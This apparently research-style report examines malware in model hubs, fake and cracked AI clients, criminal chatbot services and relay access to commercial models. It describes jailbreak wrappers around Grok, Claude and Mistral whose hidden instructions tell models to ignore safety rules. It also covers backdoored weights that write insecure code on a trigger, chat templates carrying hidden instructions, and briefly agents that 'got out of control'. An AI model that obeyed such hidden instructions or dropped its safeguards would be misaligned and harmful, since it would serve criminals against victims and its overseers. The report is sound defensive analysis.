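A cracked AI client may be riskier than a cracked photo editor in one way. A client for a hosted model still needs a paid account, so fewer uploaders can supply a working one, and a larger share of the offers may be only bait. Buyers will soon notice that the app doesn't work, but by then an infostealer may already have copied their passwords. Ruellan notes that gamers whose cheat doesn't work usually assume it is faulty and look for another.

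The comparison with pirated software is much weaker for uncensored models. Infection rates for pirated programs don't apply to a plain file of weights, which has no installer. Malicious AI files exist, but they rely on extra code or on the way a program loads the file. A fake version of the program used to run a model can carry malware, just as a fake game can.

For relay services, the piracy studies are almost irrelevant, because there is usually nothing to install.

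The 61% and 92% figures are shares of computers from small shops, mostly in Asia, on which antivirus programs found something between 2013 and 2016, so they don't give the chance that a diverted user gets infected, even for cracked clients. Telang's figures are more useful for that calculation because they compare the same people with and without visits to infringing sites. But he counted malware files and didn't measure how often they led to compromised accounts, which the calculation also requires.

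Why someone leaves the official product also matters. People mostly pirate software to avoid paying for it, so they resemble AI users who look for a cracked app because they can't afford a subscription. A novelist who is tired of refusals can download an uncensored model for free from a public hub, and may never visit the sites where infostealers are common.

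## Malware in model downloads, cracked clients and fake AI apps

Public model hubs also carry malware, usually as code hidden in the file that stores the weights or in a script that comes with it, and rarely in the weights themselves. Researchers who scanned hundreds of thousands of models found very few real attacks. Security companies report many more attacks through fake AI apps, most of which use a famous name as bait rather than the promise of an unrestricted model.

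### How a download can do harm

Programs written in Python, the usual language of AI research, often save models in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the saved model, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add a step that connects to the attacker's server, and it will run when the victim loads the model. Malicious code can also be set to run only when someone uses the model. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face, of which 22 ran their code during loading and 19 during use.

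Attackers have used pickle this way outside the laboratory. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

Safetensors is a newer format that stores only numbers and their labels, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. GGUF, the common format for repackaged copies, is also meant only for weights and settings. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the software that reads these files, but that takes much more skill than adding a step to a pickle file. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of the models it studied on Hugging Face came only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded. It also found that monthly downloads of pickle models were rising. Over 500 of the pickle-only models came from Meta, Google,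 Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, so someone who refuses to load pickle files can't use many ordinary models.

A safe format protects only against code in the weights file. Uploaders often add a script that installs other software or starts the model, and the script has the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. Criminals have also used such scripts, most prominently in the Privacy Filter case of May 2026.

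GGUF files also contain a chat template, which defines how the software presents a conversation to the model. It can include standing instructions that the user never sees. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* gives a deliberately crude example of a template with an instruction to build the password "hunter2" into any login system the model writes. Hodgkinson collected the templates of roughly 156,000 GGUF models, removed the duplicates and read the 50 or so that remained. None looked malicious. One unusual field from mradermacher, the largest repackager of uncensored models, was harmless.

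An attacker can also poison the weights by training a model to behave normally except in certain situations. For example, it might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular company. An ordinary malware scan would not detect this, because the file would contain only numbers. Researchers have built such models as experiments, but the attacks that ReversingLabs and Ali and Case caught on Hugging Face all relied on code. That is only weak evidence that poisoned weights are rare, because the investigators were looking for code. People who use uncensored models would also have trouble noticing poisoning, because they expect a model that a stranger altered on purpose to behave differently from the original.

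### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was near the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

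The script first displayed fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, where the attacker could change it without touching the repository, and ran it in a hidden window. The command downloaded a second script, which requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next file, and launched an infostealer. The infostealer took browser passwords, session cookies, Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots of every monitor. It ran once and did not set itself to run again after a restart. The attack worked only on Windows and failed silently on other systems.

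HiddenLayer, a security company, advised victims to wipe the computer before using it to log in to anything, and to replace every password and key stored there. Victims also had to end their open sessions, because a thief with a session cookie can enter an account without the password or a second login code.

The repository reached first place on the trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first and last name followed by three digits. The evidence about the downloads is less direct, and nobody has published how many were real or how many people ran the script on Windows.

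Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. The case somewhat weakens Moshirnia's argument about pirated games, that an established site protects its users through reputation. The attacker apparently faked the reputation to attract victims, as criminals had done with infected torrents. But Hugging Face could take the file down for everyone at once, which nobody can do when people share files in scattered private chat groups.

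The case is good evidence that hubs can spread malware. It doesn't show that demand for uncensored models is responsible, because the bait was a free, legitimate tool from a famous company.

HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Only one, supergemma4-26b-uncensored-gguf-v2, had "uncensored" in its name. The other five names referred to models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and one of those repositories supposedly imitated Claude's reasoning. HiddenLayer did not include the repositories' descriptions, so some of the five may also have been advertised as uncensored.

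Seven repositories that probably came from the same attacker are too few to show a preference for uncensored models, even though one in seven is far above those models' share of the hub, which Sokhansanj put at about 0.4%. Attackers also imitate models that people are searching for, so their choices wouldn't necessarily match the mix of models on the hub.

Five of the six names included "GGUF". Users who had learned to avoid pickle files might have felt safe downloading them, but the malware was in the script next to the weights.

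The attacker's identity is unknown. One of the servers involved had also supplied a file connected with an earlier attack on JavaScript programmers. According to The Hacker News, researchers attribute the malware in that attack to a Chinese group called Silver Fox, but HiddenLayer describes the two campaigns only as "possibly linked".

### What "unsafe" means in a hub scan

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malware and warns visitors about unsafe ones, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Hugging Face also uses findings from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Totals from such scans can look alarming because many count models that could run code, whether or not the code is harmful.

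Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories by April 2025. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the repositories if each model has its own. However, the company treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent". That rule is sensible for deciding which files to block, but it means the 3.7% can't be used as an infection rate.

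Journalists have confused models that can run arbitrary code with models that contain malicious code. In January 2024, Protect AI announced that 3,354 of more than 400,000 models used functions that can run arbitrary code, and that Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) reported that all 3,354 "had malicious code", but the scan had not established this.

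Many flagged models are in everyday use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 models from Protect AI's database and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. One is a sentiment classifier, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. It has over 655,000 downloads and was flagged because of its pickle file. Such models are probably ordinary ones in a risky format. But Nguyen and colleagues found no sign in the code they analyzed that developers checked where a model came from before loading it, so a real attack could spread through the same projects.

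Ali and Case got much lower numbers by running the models. They loaded each one on an isolated computer, gave it some input, and recorded which files it opened, which programs it started and which servers it contacted. They also cite MalHug, an earlier project that looked for suspicious code in the files.

| Scan | Models examined | Models flagged | What the flag means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, January 2024 | Over 400,000 | 3,354 | Could run arbitrary code |
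| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | Unsafe or suspicious, whatever the intent |
| MalHug | Over 705,000 | 91 | Contained malicious code |
| Ali and Case, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | Did something harmful when run |

The last row covers models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. About one in 2,600 was malicious. The researchers also examined 30,000 models on the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, and found none that were malicious.

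Even one in 2,600 overstates the danger to users. Most of the 41 models had names like "picklescan-bypass-poc" ("poc" means "proof of concept"), which suggests that security researchers uploaded them to test the scanners. Nine came from a single account, and 35 had no recorded downloads.

Ali and Case classified only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One posed as a language model that should have needed about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10 kilobytes. It opened a reverse shell, and people or automated systems had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The other, which had no downloads, sent information about the victim's computer to outside servers. Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it, but it was still on the hub in September.

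By 19 August the researchers had scanned another 224,164 models on Hugging Face and found 105 more malicious ones, including two more examples of real-world malware. That brings the real-world examples to four in about 329,000 models, or one in 82,000.

This figure is probably too low. Ali and Case ran the models on Linux, so they could miss attacks that work only on Windows. Their list of 41 doesn't include any of the five GGUF repositories that anthfu uploaded on 24 April, in the middle of the scan period. The scan probably missed them because the malicious code was in a separate script and worked only on Windows.

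Ordinary scanners have the opposite problem of raising too many false alarms. Four of them together flagged 565 models in a sample of 10,000, but Ali and Case could confirm only eight as malicious, or about 70 false alarms for every correct detection. Their own tool caught five of the eight. Hugging Face's scanner had fully flagged only six of the 41 malicious models, but many of those files were designed to get past scanners, so it may do better against typical malware.

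### Are uncensored models infected more often?

Nobody seems to have measured how often uncensored models contain malware. Lin and colleagues counted Hugging Face's "not for all audiences" labels, but those warn about content, not malware. Of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's study, at least 40 had names that gave no hint of being uncensored. But uncensored models make up only 0.4% of Hugging Face, so they would account for less than one of the 41 even if they were infected at the average rate. The study therefore doesn't show that they are safer than other models.

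Uncensored models could be either more or less likely than official ones to expose users to malware. Many are repackaged copies in GGUF, which protects their users from pickle attacks. But people often have to get uncensored models from anonymous hobbyists, whereas they can get official models from the developer's own page.

A researcher could scan the 12,360 repositories in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* and compare them with ordinary models of the same format, age and popularity, but real malware is rare enough to make this difficult. At a rate of one in 82,000, the expected number of infected repositories is 0.15. Even if uncensored models were ten times as likely to be infected, the expected number would be only 1.5, and the researcher would find none about 22% of the time.

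Scanning the repositories now on the hub would also miss malware that Hugging Face had already removed. A better study would check new uploads every day for at least a year, run their scripts on Windows as well as Linux, and record how many people downloaded each upload. It could probably detect a very large difference in risk, but not a small one.

### Cracked clients

Customers expect a cracked client to be a program they run, so an attacker who offers one doesn't need to hide code in a model. In 2025, three packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, targeted Mac users of the AI code editor Cursor with the promise of "the cheapest Cursor API". Cursor charges extra for some of the best models, and Boychenko (2025), in *Backdooring the IDE*, thinks the offer was aimed at developers who wanted to avoid those fees.

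The packages sent the user's Cursor login to the attacker and then replaced part of the real editor with the attacker's code. At least one also turned off automatic updates, which might otherwise have restored the original file. While the victim kept using the editor, the attacker could run commands through it and read any project the victim opened. A victim who worked on a company's software could expose the employer as well.

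The packages had over 3,200 downloads when Boychenko found them. There were probably fewer victims than that, because automated systems also download npm packages and some people may have downloaded more than one. The advertising was in Chinese, so the packages may have attracted people who had difficulty buying access officially, as well as people who wanted a low price.

In August 2026, *RevStealer Is Built to Be Silent* (Uzan, 2026) reported that attackers were offering a program called "Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop", which supposedly gave free access to a paid model. The program installed an infostealer that looked for session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and password manager data. The attackers distributed the malware through GitHub and game-cheat-themed sites, so they may have been targeting people who download infected cheats.

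### One payload under many names

Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* is the best source on how attackers choose their bait. Since February 2026, attackers who are probably a single group have used GitHub to offer fake versions of more than 25 software brands. Trend Micro found 38 different archives, all of which installed Vidar, an infostealer, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send internet traffic through the victim's computer so that an attack on somebody else appears to come from the victim's home.

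Two of the 22 archives that Trend Micro names were called WormGPT and KawaiiGPT, after the criminal chatbots. People who downloaded them presumably wanted a model that would help with hacking or fraud, or were curious about one. The other 20 imitated products such as Claude, GitHub Copilot, the video generators Seedance and LTX, a voice changer, a YouTube downloader and a 3D printing program. When GitHub removed a repository, the attackers opened a new account and tried another name.

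They also exploited a leak at Anthropic, which accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 31 March 2026. Within 48 hours, the group was offering "leaked" copies that contained its malware. The security company Zscaler found one near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Its page advertised "unlocked" business features and no message limits. Samaa TV reported that the page also advertised free use and a "jailbreak mode".

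The leak could not have made any of this possible, because it exposed only the program that runs on the user's computer, not the model on Anthropic's servers. But someone who doesn't know how the product works could easily believe the offer.

Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that three of them distributed malware. Most of the others may have been harmless copies of the leaked code. According to a summary of the company's follow-up, *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, one malicious repository collected 838 stars, and the latest version of its payload was downloaded at least 533 times. That count excludes earlier versions but includes any copies that were never opened.

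Criminals have used jailbreaks as bait in at least one other campaign. Trend Micro's list of the campaign's fake GitHub repositories includes AI-Jailbreaks and Grok-3, alongside game cheats and a tool for faking a cryptocurrency balance. The campaign spread Lumma Stealer, an infostealer that people searching for cracked software also encounter.

### Fake versions of free apps

Many victims are only looking for the official product. From January to early May 2026, Kaspersky (2026) detected more than 92,000 attacks that used malware or other unwanted programs disguised as AI services. Fake ChatGPT apps accounted for 49%, and fake Claude and Gemini apps for 18% each. These are detections on computers that already had Kaspersky's software, and they include programs that are only a nuisance, so they don't measure how many people lost anything.

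ChatGPT has a free version, so people in most countries don't need a cracked one. Attackers reach them by putting fake downloads in their search results. TechRadar's *Hackers exploit OpenClaw to spread malware via GitHub* describes a user who searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. Bing's AI suggestion linked directly to a malicious repository, which stayed up for eight days.

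In another campaign, Google ads for ChatGPT led to a page on ChatGPT's real website. The attackers had used the site's conversation-sharing feature to display a false notice that the web version was down. The notice directed users to a fake desktop app, according to *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), an alert from Azerbaijan's government.

Kaspersky's *New malware posing as an AI assistant steals user data* describes one of these attacks, in which people who searched for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 saw an ad for a fake DeepSeek site. The site offered Windows users a choice of Ollama or LM Studio, two real programs for running models at home, and installed malware along with whichever they picked. The victims also got working software, so they had no obvious reason to suspect anything. This attack came close to the market for uncensored models, because anyone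 who wants to run one needs a program like these.

### Restriction, price or fame

The lure matters because only some of these infections would result from restrictions on AI. A person who downloads a fake WormGPT after a chatbot has refused a request may have done so because of the refusal. Someone who falls for "Claude Opus 5 Free Desktop" is more likely to be trying to avoid paying, and someone who clicks on a fake ChatGPT ad was probably looking for the official service. The fake Claude Code combined a famous name with free use and a jailbreak, so nobody can tell from the download count which of these attracted people.

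In the published evidence, the most common lure is a famous product's name. Offers of free or cheap access are also common, while promises of an unrestricted model are a small part of the total. These figures count names and detections, not victims, and one fake WormGPT could have more victims than ten fake video editors. Security companies also have little reason to report cracked AI clients that turn out to be clean, so their reports can't show how likely a cracked client is to be infected.

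Removing restrictions might not reduce the number of fake apps by much, because attackers can rename the same payload in minutes. The group Trend Micro followed would still have had about 20 other names to use. But removing restrictions could protect individual users if people who no longer had to look for an unrestricted model stayed with the official app.

Restricting access could also make the fame lures more effective. Where the official ChatGPT or Claude app is unavailable, people who want it have to look elsewhere, and fake copies don't have to compete with an official download. Kaspersky or another antivirus company could test this by comparing how often its users encounter fake AI apps in countries with and without official access, before and after a change in availability. The screenshots from infected computers that Ruellan and colleagues studied could help researchers examine the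 other lures, because they often show what the victim was trying to download.

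## What criminal AI services really sell

Attackers can use WormGPT's name as bait because sellers have offered real chatbots under it since 2023. Researchers have examined WormGPT and many of its competitors by buying access, reading the code or getting the chatbot to reveal its instructions. Most of the services they could identify ran on ordinary models, either jailbroken commercial models or open-weight ones. Some sellers took buyers' money and delivered nothing.

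### The market in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of these services in *Malla*, their word for a malicious application built on a language model. They counted 212 such applications, but only 14 were services for sale, which they found among 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were free chatbots that people had set up on two public websites, Poe and FlowGPT.

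Some of those 198 may have had little to do with crime. The researchers shortlisted them with a program that detects "not safe for work" text, then kept any that gave a usable answer to a request for malicious code, a phishing email or a phishing site. A jailbroken chatbot built for erotic stories could pass this test. The projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary projects, but nobody knows how many of those uses were criminal.

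Lin and colleagues identified eight underlying models, six from OpenAI or Anthropic and two uncensored. They also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, all but three from the free projects.

Three of the paid services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, relied on two older OpenAI models that would answer almost anything without a jailbreak. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024. By March, only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. But 24 of the 25 advertisements they had found for criminal AI services were still up, so counting advertisements would have greatly overestimated what customers could buy.

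The services' prices ranged from $5 to $199. Lin and colleagues consider this cheap because the Charybdis worm, a conventional piece of malware, cost $399. But two months of BLACKHATGPT, the most expensive service, would have cost almost as much, and customers would still have had to get the chatbot to produce working malware.

Buyers might not receive the chatbot at all. The researchers paid for ten services and received seven, because the sellers of BLACKHATGPT, FraudGPT and WormGPT took their money and never gave them access. Two other sellers provided free samples, and the seller of DarkBERT refused to deal with them after their questions aroused suspicion. Ten orders is a small sample, but other WormGPT customers had the same complaint. WormGPT did exist, since SlashNext had tested it.

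Herley and Florêncio expected this sort of cheating in markets open to newcomers. Reviews gave buyers some protection, since all four services that received steady praise on their listing pages delivered. But none of the listing pages carried a scam report, even for WormGPT and FraudGPT, so buyers had to find the complaints in other discussions.

WormGPT still made money. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged about $990 and the 57 Ether payments about $27, which is odd because the study lists the service at €109 a month. The researchers write that the amounts matched the selling prices, so WormGPT may have offered other subscription plans. The 84 payments probably came from at most 84 customers, some of whom, like the researchers, may have received nothing.

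### How well the early products worked

Lin and colleagues gave the nine services 31 requests taken from sellers' demonstrations. The two best, EscapeGPT and DarkGPT, wrote code that compiled (passed the basic checks needed to run it) about two-thirds of the time. XXXGPT did so only 5% of the time. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and scored 22%, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and scored 57%.

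Code that compiles may still be useless to a criminal. Two security professionals examined 30 samples that had compiled and evaded antivirus products, and judged 26 malicious. Some stole browser cookies or deleted files.

The services did much worse when the researchers asked for attacks on two known flaws in a real program. Of the 50 attack programs they produced, 22 compiled and none worked. Eight of the 22 only printed a description of the flaw, and another eight fetched a web page about it. Seven programs from the wider test worked against training software with deliberate security holes. The services could therefore produce simple attacks but not adapt them to a specific target.

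The phishing was also fairly poor. In a test, 83 people recognized 78% of the AI-written phishing emails and 69% of ordinary phishing emails. For phishing websites, the figures were 73% and 58%. People might do better in real life, because the researchers hid the senders' addresses and the web addresses, which often give phishing away. But the participants knew they were looking for phishing, and they wrongly flagged more than a third of the harmless emails.

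The sellers' sample requests may explain part of the difference. About 77% of the AI-written emails urgently demanded personal information, compared with 30% of the ordinary phishing emails, which more often tried to start a conversation. An experienced fraudster could have asked the same chatbot for something subtler.

These results all come from models available in 2023. A criminal AI service can improve overnight, without any work by its operator, if the company that makes its underlying model releases a better one.

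### New products under an old name

Researchers have identified the models behind two of the WormGPT copycats. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that appeared on a crime forum in February 2025. The security company Cato Networks concluded that it was a jailbreak wrapper around Grok, xAI's chatbot.

The hidden instructions of another WormGPT included the phrase "the standard Mixtral model", which refers to an open-weight model from Mistral. Researchers who examined it thought someone had also trained it on criminal material, according to Malwarebytes' *Jailbroken AIs are helping cybercriminals to hone their craft* (2025). If so, it was more than a wrapper, but the seller hadn't built a model from scratch.

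WormGPT 4 went on sale in September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Unit 42 asked it for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, and it immediately wrote a ransomware script and a note giving the victim 72 hours to pay. Unit 42 calls the script functional in one place and rudimentary in another. Lifetime access costs less than five months' subscription, so the seller may not have expected customers to stay long or planned to stay in business.

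Unit 42 got KawaiiGPT to write a fake bank email, a script for moving between computers on a network, and a script for stealing saved emails. One update to users from KawaiiGPT's creator mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude". This hints, but doesn't prove, that the tool depends on those models, despite the claim that it is a custom model.

### Kriminal

There is better evidence about Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that the security company ThreatDown investigated in August 2026. It has a free version and four paid plans, from $12.99 to $99 a month. Customers can also buy extras, such as a dossier on a person for less than a dollar. Kriminal markets itself on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (Todd, *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*).

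ThreatDown's researchers read the code of Kriminal's website and found Grok listed as its main engine. They then asked the chatbot to drop its persona and identify itself, and it answered that it was Grok 4. It also revealed the instructions that Kriminal adds to every request, which tell the model to ignore its safety rules.

A chatbot's statement about its own identity is weak evidence, because models sometimes get this wrong and an operator can tell one what to answer. The code is stronger evidence, since Kriminal had no obvious reason to fake code that contradicted its advertising. The evidence that Kriminal used Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude as the model for long documents but doesn't show how Kriminal got access, and the chatbot's answers didn't confirm its use.

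Kriminal's customers pay $12.99 to avoid refusals and the work of writing a jailbreak. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* presents that price as a warning that criminals can now afford the best AI, but Kriminal didn't make powerful AI cheap, since anyone can use ordinary chatbots for little or nothing.

Kriminal depends on other companies, which gives them a way to stop it. Grok's rules forbid jailbreaking and reselling its answers, so xAI could close the accounts that Kriminal uses. SiliconANGLE reported that neither company had said publicly whether it had done so. But Kriminal could then open new accounts or switch to another model. The services that ran on OpenAI's retired models might have survived if their operators had switched models.

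ThreatDown found that WormGPT, DadGPT and Xanthorox also relied on legitimate technology companies. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a similar product, a commercial hacking tool that a Russian-speaking seller called Trim built on jailbroken Claude models. Such operators need access to the commercial model, through either a paid account or a stolen key.

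Other services make similar promises at very different prices. Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* ("An $8 subscription. An uncensored model. A cyberweapons supermarket opens on the darknet"), covers the security company Trellix's work on MessiahGPT. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos found Luciferus, a subscription service that could generate malware and was offered as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Help Net Security's *DIG AI* describes an uncensored assistant on the darknet and warns that it could help terrorists as well as criminals.

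### The leaked source code

In December 2026, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and the AI Talent Hub at ITMO University published an analysis of leaked source code from a criminal AI service. Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026) ("Ordinary language models are sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI'") gives the main findings.

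The service ran on an open-weight Mistral model with hidden instructions to act as an AI without restrictions. It based its answers on publicly available cybersecurity articles. Its sellers advertised two features that did not exist. The first was automatically scanning a computer's ports, the numbered channels through which other machines connect to it, to look for a way in. The second was generating polymorphic viruses, which keep changing their code to avoid detection.

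Customers therefore paid for a model they could have downloaded for free, and it summarized articles that were also free. Some may have been satisfied, since the model would still answer questions and a chat window is easier to use than a downloaded model. But a customer who needed a port scanner didn't get one. Port scanners can be downloaded for free because network administrators use them too.

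About 200 of the more than 4,000 people who had registered, or roughly 5%, had bought paid access. Positive Technologies and ITMO found that sellers of such services charge $60 to $700. If this service charged a price in that range and each customer paid once, it took in $12,000 to $140,000. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026) ("Novice attackers are being sold ordinary neural networks as hacking software") instead gives $20 to $50 a month for ordinary subscriptions. The two price ranges may cover different products or lengths of access.

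Source code is much better evidence than an advertisement or a chatbot's answers, because it shows what the product could do. But this code comes from a single service, and one careless enough to leak its code may be worse than average in other ways.

The leak also gives a rare count of paying customers. Most figures for other services come from the operators or measure something else:

| Service | Price | Reported following | Where the number comes from |
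|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €109 a month | 84 payments | Cryptocurrency records |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month | 571 subscribers | Its Telegram channel |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | Over 500 registered users | Its creator |
| Kriminal | Free to $99 a month | Over 2,300 active users | Its own dashboard |
| Leaked service | $60–700 for services of this kind | Over 4,000 registered users, about 200 paying | Positive Technologies and ITMO |

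Some followers of a criminal AI service are journalists and security researchers, and others only ever try the free version. Kriminal also claims to have handled over 18,400 messages, which would be only about eight per active user. If 5% of its claimed users paid, as in the leaked service, it would have about 115 paying customers and earn between $1,500 and $11,400 a month before model costs.

### Swindles or shortcuts

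This evidence could mean that criminal AI services mostly swindle would-be criminals or that they let people commit crimes they previously lacked the skill for, and both can be true of the same product. Kriminal's operator apparently lied about where its model came from, but customers still got Grok 4, which is far more capable than the model reportedly behind the original WormGPT. A custom model built by a small criminal group would probably have been less capable than Grok 4.

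Customers of the leaked service fared worse, and those who ordered FraudGPT may have received nothing. The substitution rate depends on such differences. Someone who buys Kriminal after being refused by ChatGPT has probably found a working alternative, at least until xAI intervenes. Buying a fake virus generator doesn't provide one, although the buyer can still download an uncensored model.

Unit 42 takes the second reading, arguing that these tools favor "scale over skill" and give almost anyone abilities that used to require expertise. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* also warns that uncensored services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. They probably do lower it for writing a fluent phishing email in a foreign language.

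Unit 42's ransomware tests are less convincing, because the script locks files on a computer that the criminal must already have broken into, which is the hardest part of the crime. Unit 42 writes that KawaiiGPT leaves the user free "to focus solely on breaching the target system", but a novice usually can't do that.

Another security company, BI.ZONE, examined over 7,400 posts from forums and Telegram channels for its *Threat Zone 2026* and found that most of the advanced attack tools on offer were based on open-source software for security testing. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* explains that these tools can plan a whole attack, but the plan doesn't always work. A user who can't interpret the output and carry out the next step by hand will probably get stuck.

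AI models can carry out attacks with little or no human help, even if most products on the forums can't. Positive Technologies and ITMO studied 55 documented uses of AI in cyberattacks and found five in which the model acted this way. Some of the five were authorized searches for flaws or tests in which AI agents got out of control, so they weren't all crimes. But they show that BI.ZONE goes too far when it adds that even the most advanced models can't carry out an attack on their own.

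Academic researchers have also found that most criminals get limited use out of AI. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes its study with Cambridge and Strathclyde, which drew on a database of more than 100 million forum posts. Most offenders lacked the skills or resources to do anything very new with AI. It helped them most with disguising patterns that defenders look for and running social media bots for harassment and fraud.

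Forum studies can miss the most capable criminals. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) notes that capable attackers leave far fewer traces on forums. Its example is VoidLink, advanced malware that a developer with deep security knowledge produced with AI. This is a serious gap in the evidence about AI and cybercrime generally, but it matters less for the claim about skill, because that claim is about novices, who do ask for help on forums.

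Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported that high costs, restricted access and habit had kept criminals from adopting AI, but that all three were starting to weaken. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly used AI to speed up routine work and were adopting fully autonomous hacking systems more slowly than expected. Faster routine work can still lead to more victims, even if criminals don't learn new kinds of crime.

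### Who benefits from alarm

Much of the research on the newer services comes from cybersecurity companies, which profit when customers are frightened. Unit 42's article promotes the company's own AI security assessment before it describes WormGPT 4. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* says that criminal AI has moved "from experimentation to industrialization", a strong claim about a market with known customer numbers in the hundreds.

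According to the article on DIG AI, mentions and use of malicious AI tools on crime forums rose by more than 200% in 2024–2025. A mention could be an advertisement, a complaint about a scam or a link to a news story, so mentions could triple without any increase in use. Part of the rise might come from criminals discussing news coverage of tools such as WormGPT.

Security companies don't always exaggerate the threat. One found that a "hacker AI" was an ordinary model with invented features, and BI.ZONE warned that such tools can't replace skill. Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that only a limited number of criminals currently use generative AI in their toolkits. Security companies also see more of attacks than most academics do, because they can see what happens on their customers' computers.

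### Tracing harm to a service

Tests of criminal AI services show what the services can produce, but not whether customers have used that output against anyone. Police or prosecutors could establish such use if they found an offender's chat history on a seized computer, or a subscription payment followed by a fraud that used the chatbot's text. Researchers could also search a service's leaked logs for the names of companies that were later attacked.

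The clearest case of harm to victims involves a commercial coding assistant. Sophos' *AI セキュリティ 2026 年版* (2026) ("AI Security 2026") describes an attacker the company found inside a customer's network in May 2026, who was using the assistant to run about a dozen AI agents. Each agent wrote malware in its own virtual machine and tested whether it could get past products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. The agents produced about 80 modules and more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and shortened weeks of manual work to days. The attacker then used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware.

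Other criminals also use mainstream products this way. Cisco's Talos group studied chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), these records came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and hackers at every skill level mostly used closed models. The hackers easily got past the safeguards. For people who can do that, a criminal AI service offers little except convenience.

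These cases may make commercial tools look more important than they are, because using those tools leaves more evidence. Sophos could observe its attacker over many rounds of testing, and coding assistants keep detailed records that a careless user can expose. A phishing victim usually can't tell whether Kriminal, ChatGPT or a person wrote the email.

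## Resold and stolen access to commercial models

Both a hacker and an honest programmer in Shanghai need an Anthropic account to use Claude. Someone who can't get one can use a relay service, and may end up on an account that somebody else pays for. Researchers have tested relays by buying access, comparing the answers with official ones, and sending planted keys through the relays to see whether anyone would use the keys.

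### How a relay works

An application that uses a hosted model normally sends its requests to the AI company's server. A relay's customer sends them to the relay instead, with a key that the relay has issued. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the relay then picks an account from a pool it controls, forwards the request with that account's key, returns the reply to the customer and records how many tokens to charge for.

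Encryption doesn't hide the conversation from the relay. The customer's computer encrypts each request for the relay's server, which decrypts it and opens a second encrypted connection to the AI company. The operator can therefore read, copy or change the prompt, the reply, and any files or passwords that a coding agent has included. Customers have no reliable way to detect a change. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no AI provider signs its replies in a way that would let customers check whether they had been altered.

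The AI company sees only the relay's account. If a customer asks for something dangerous, the company can close that account, but the customer can continue through another. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that suppliers can replace a closed account within hours.

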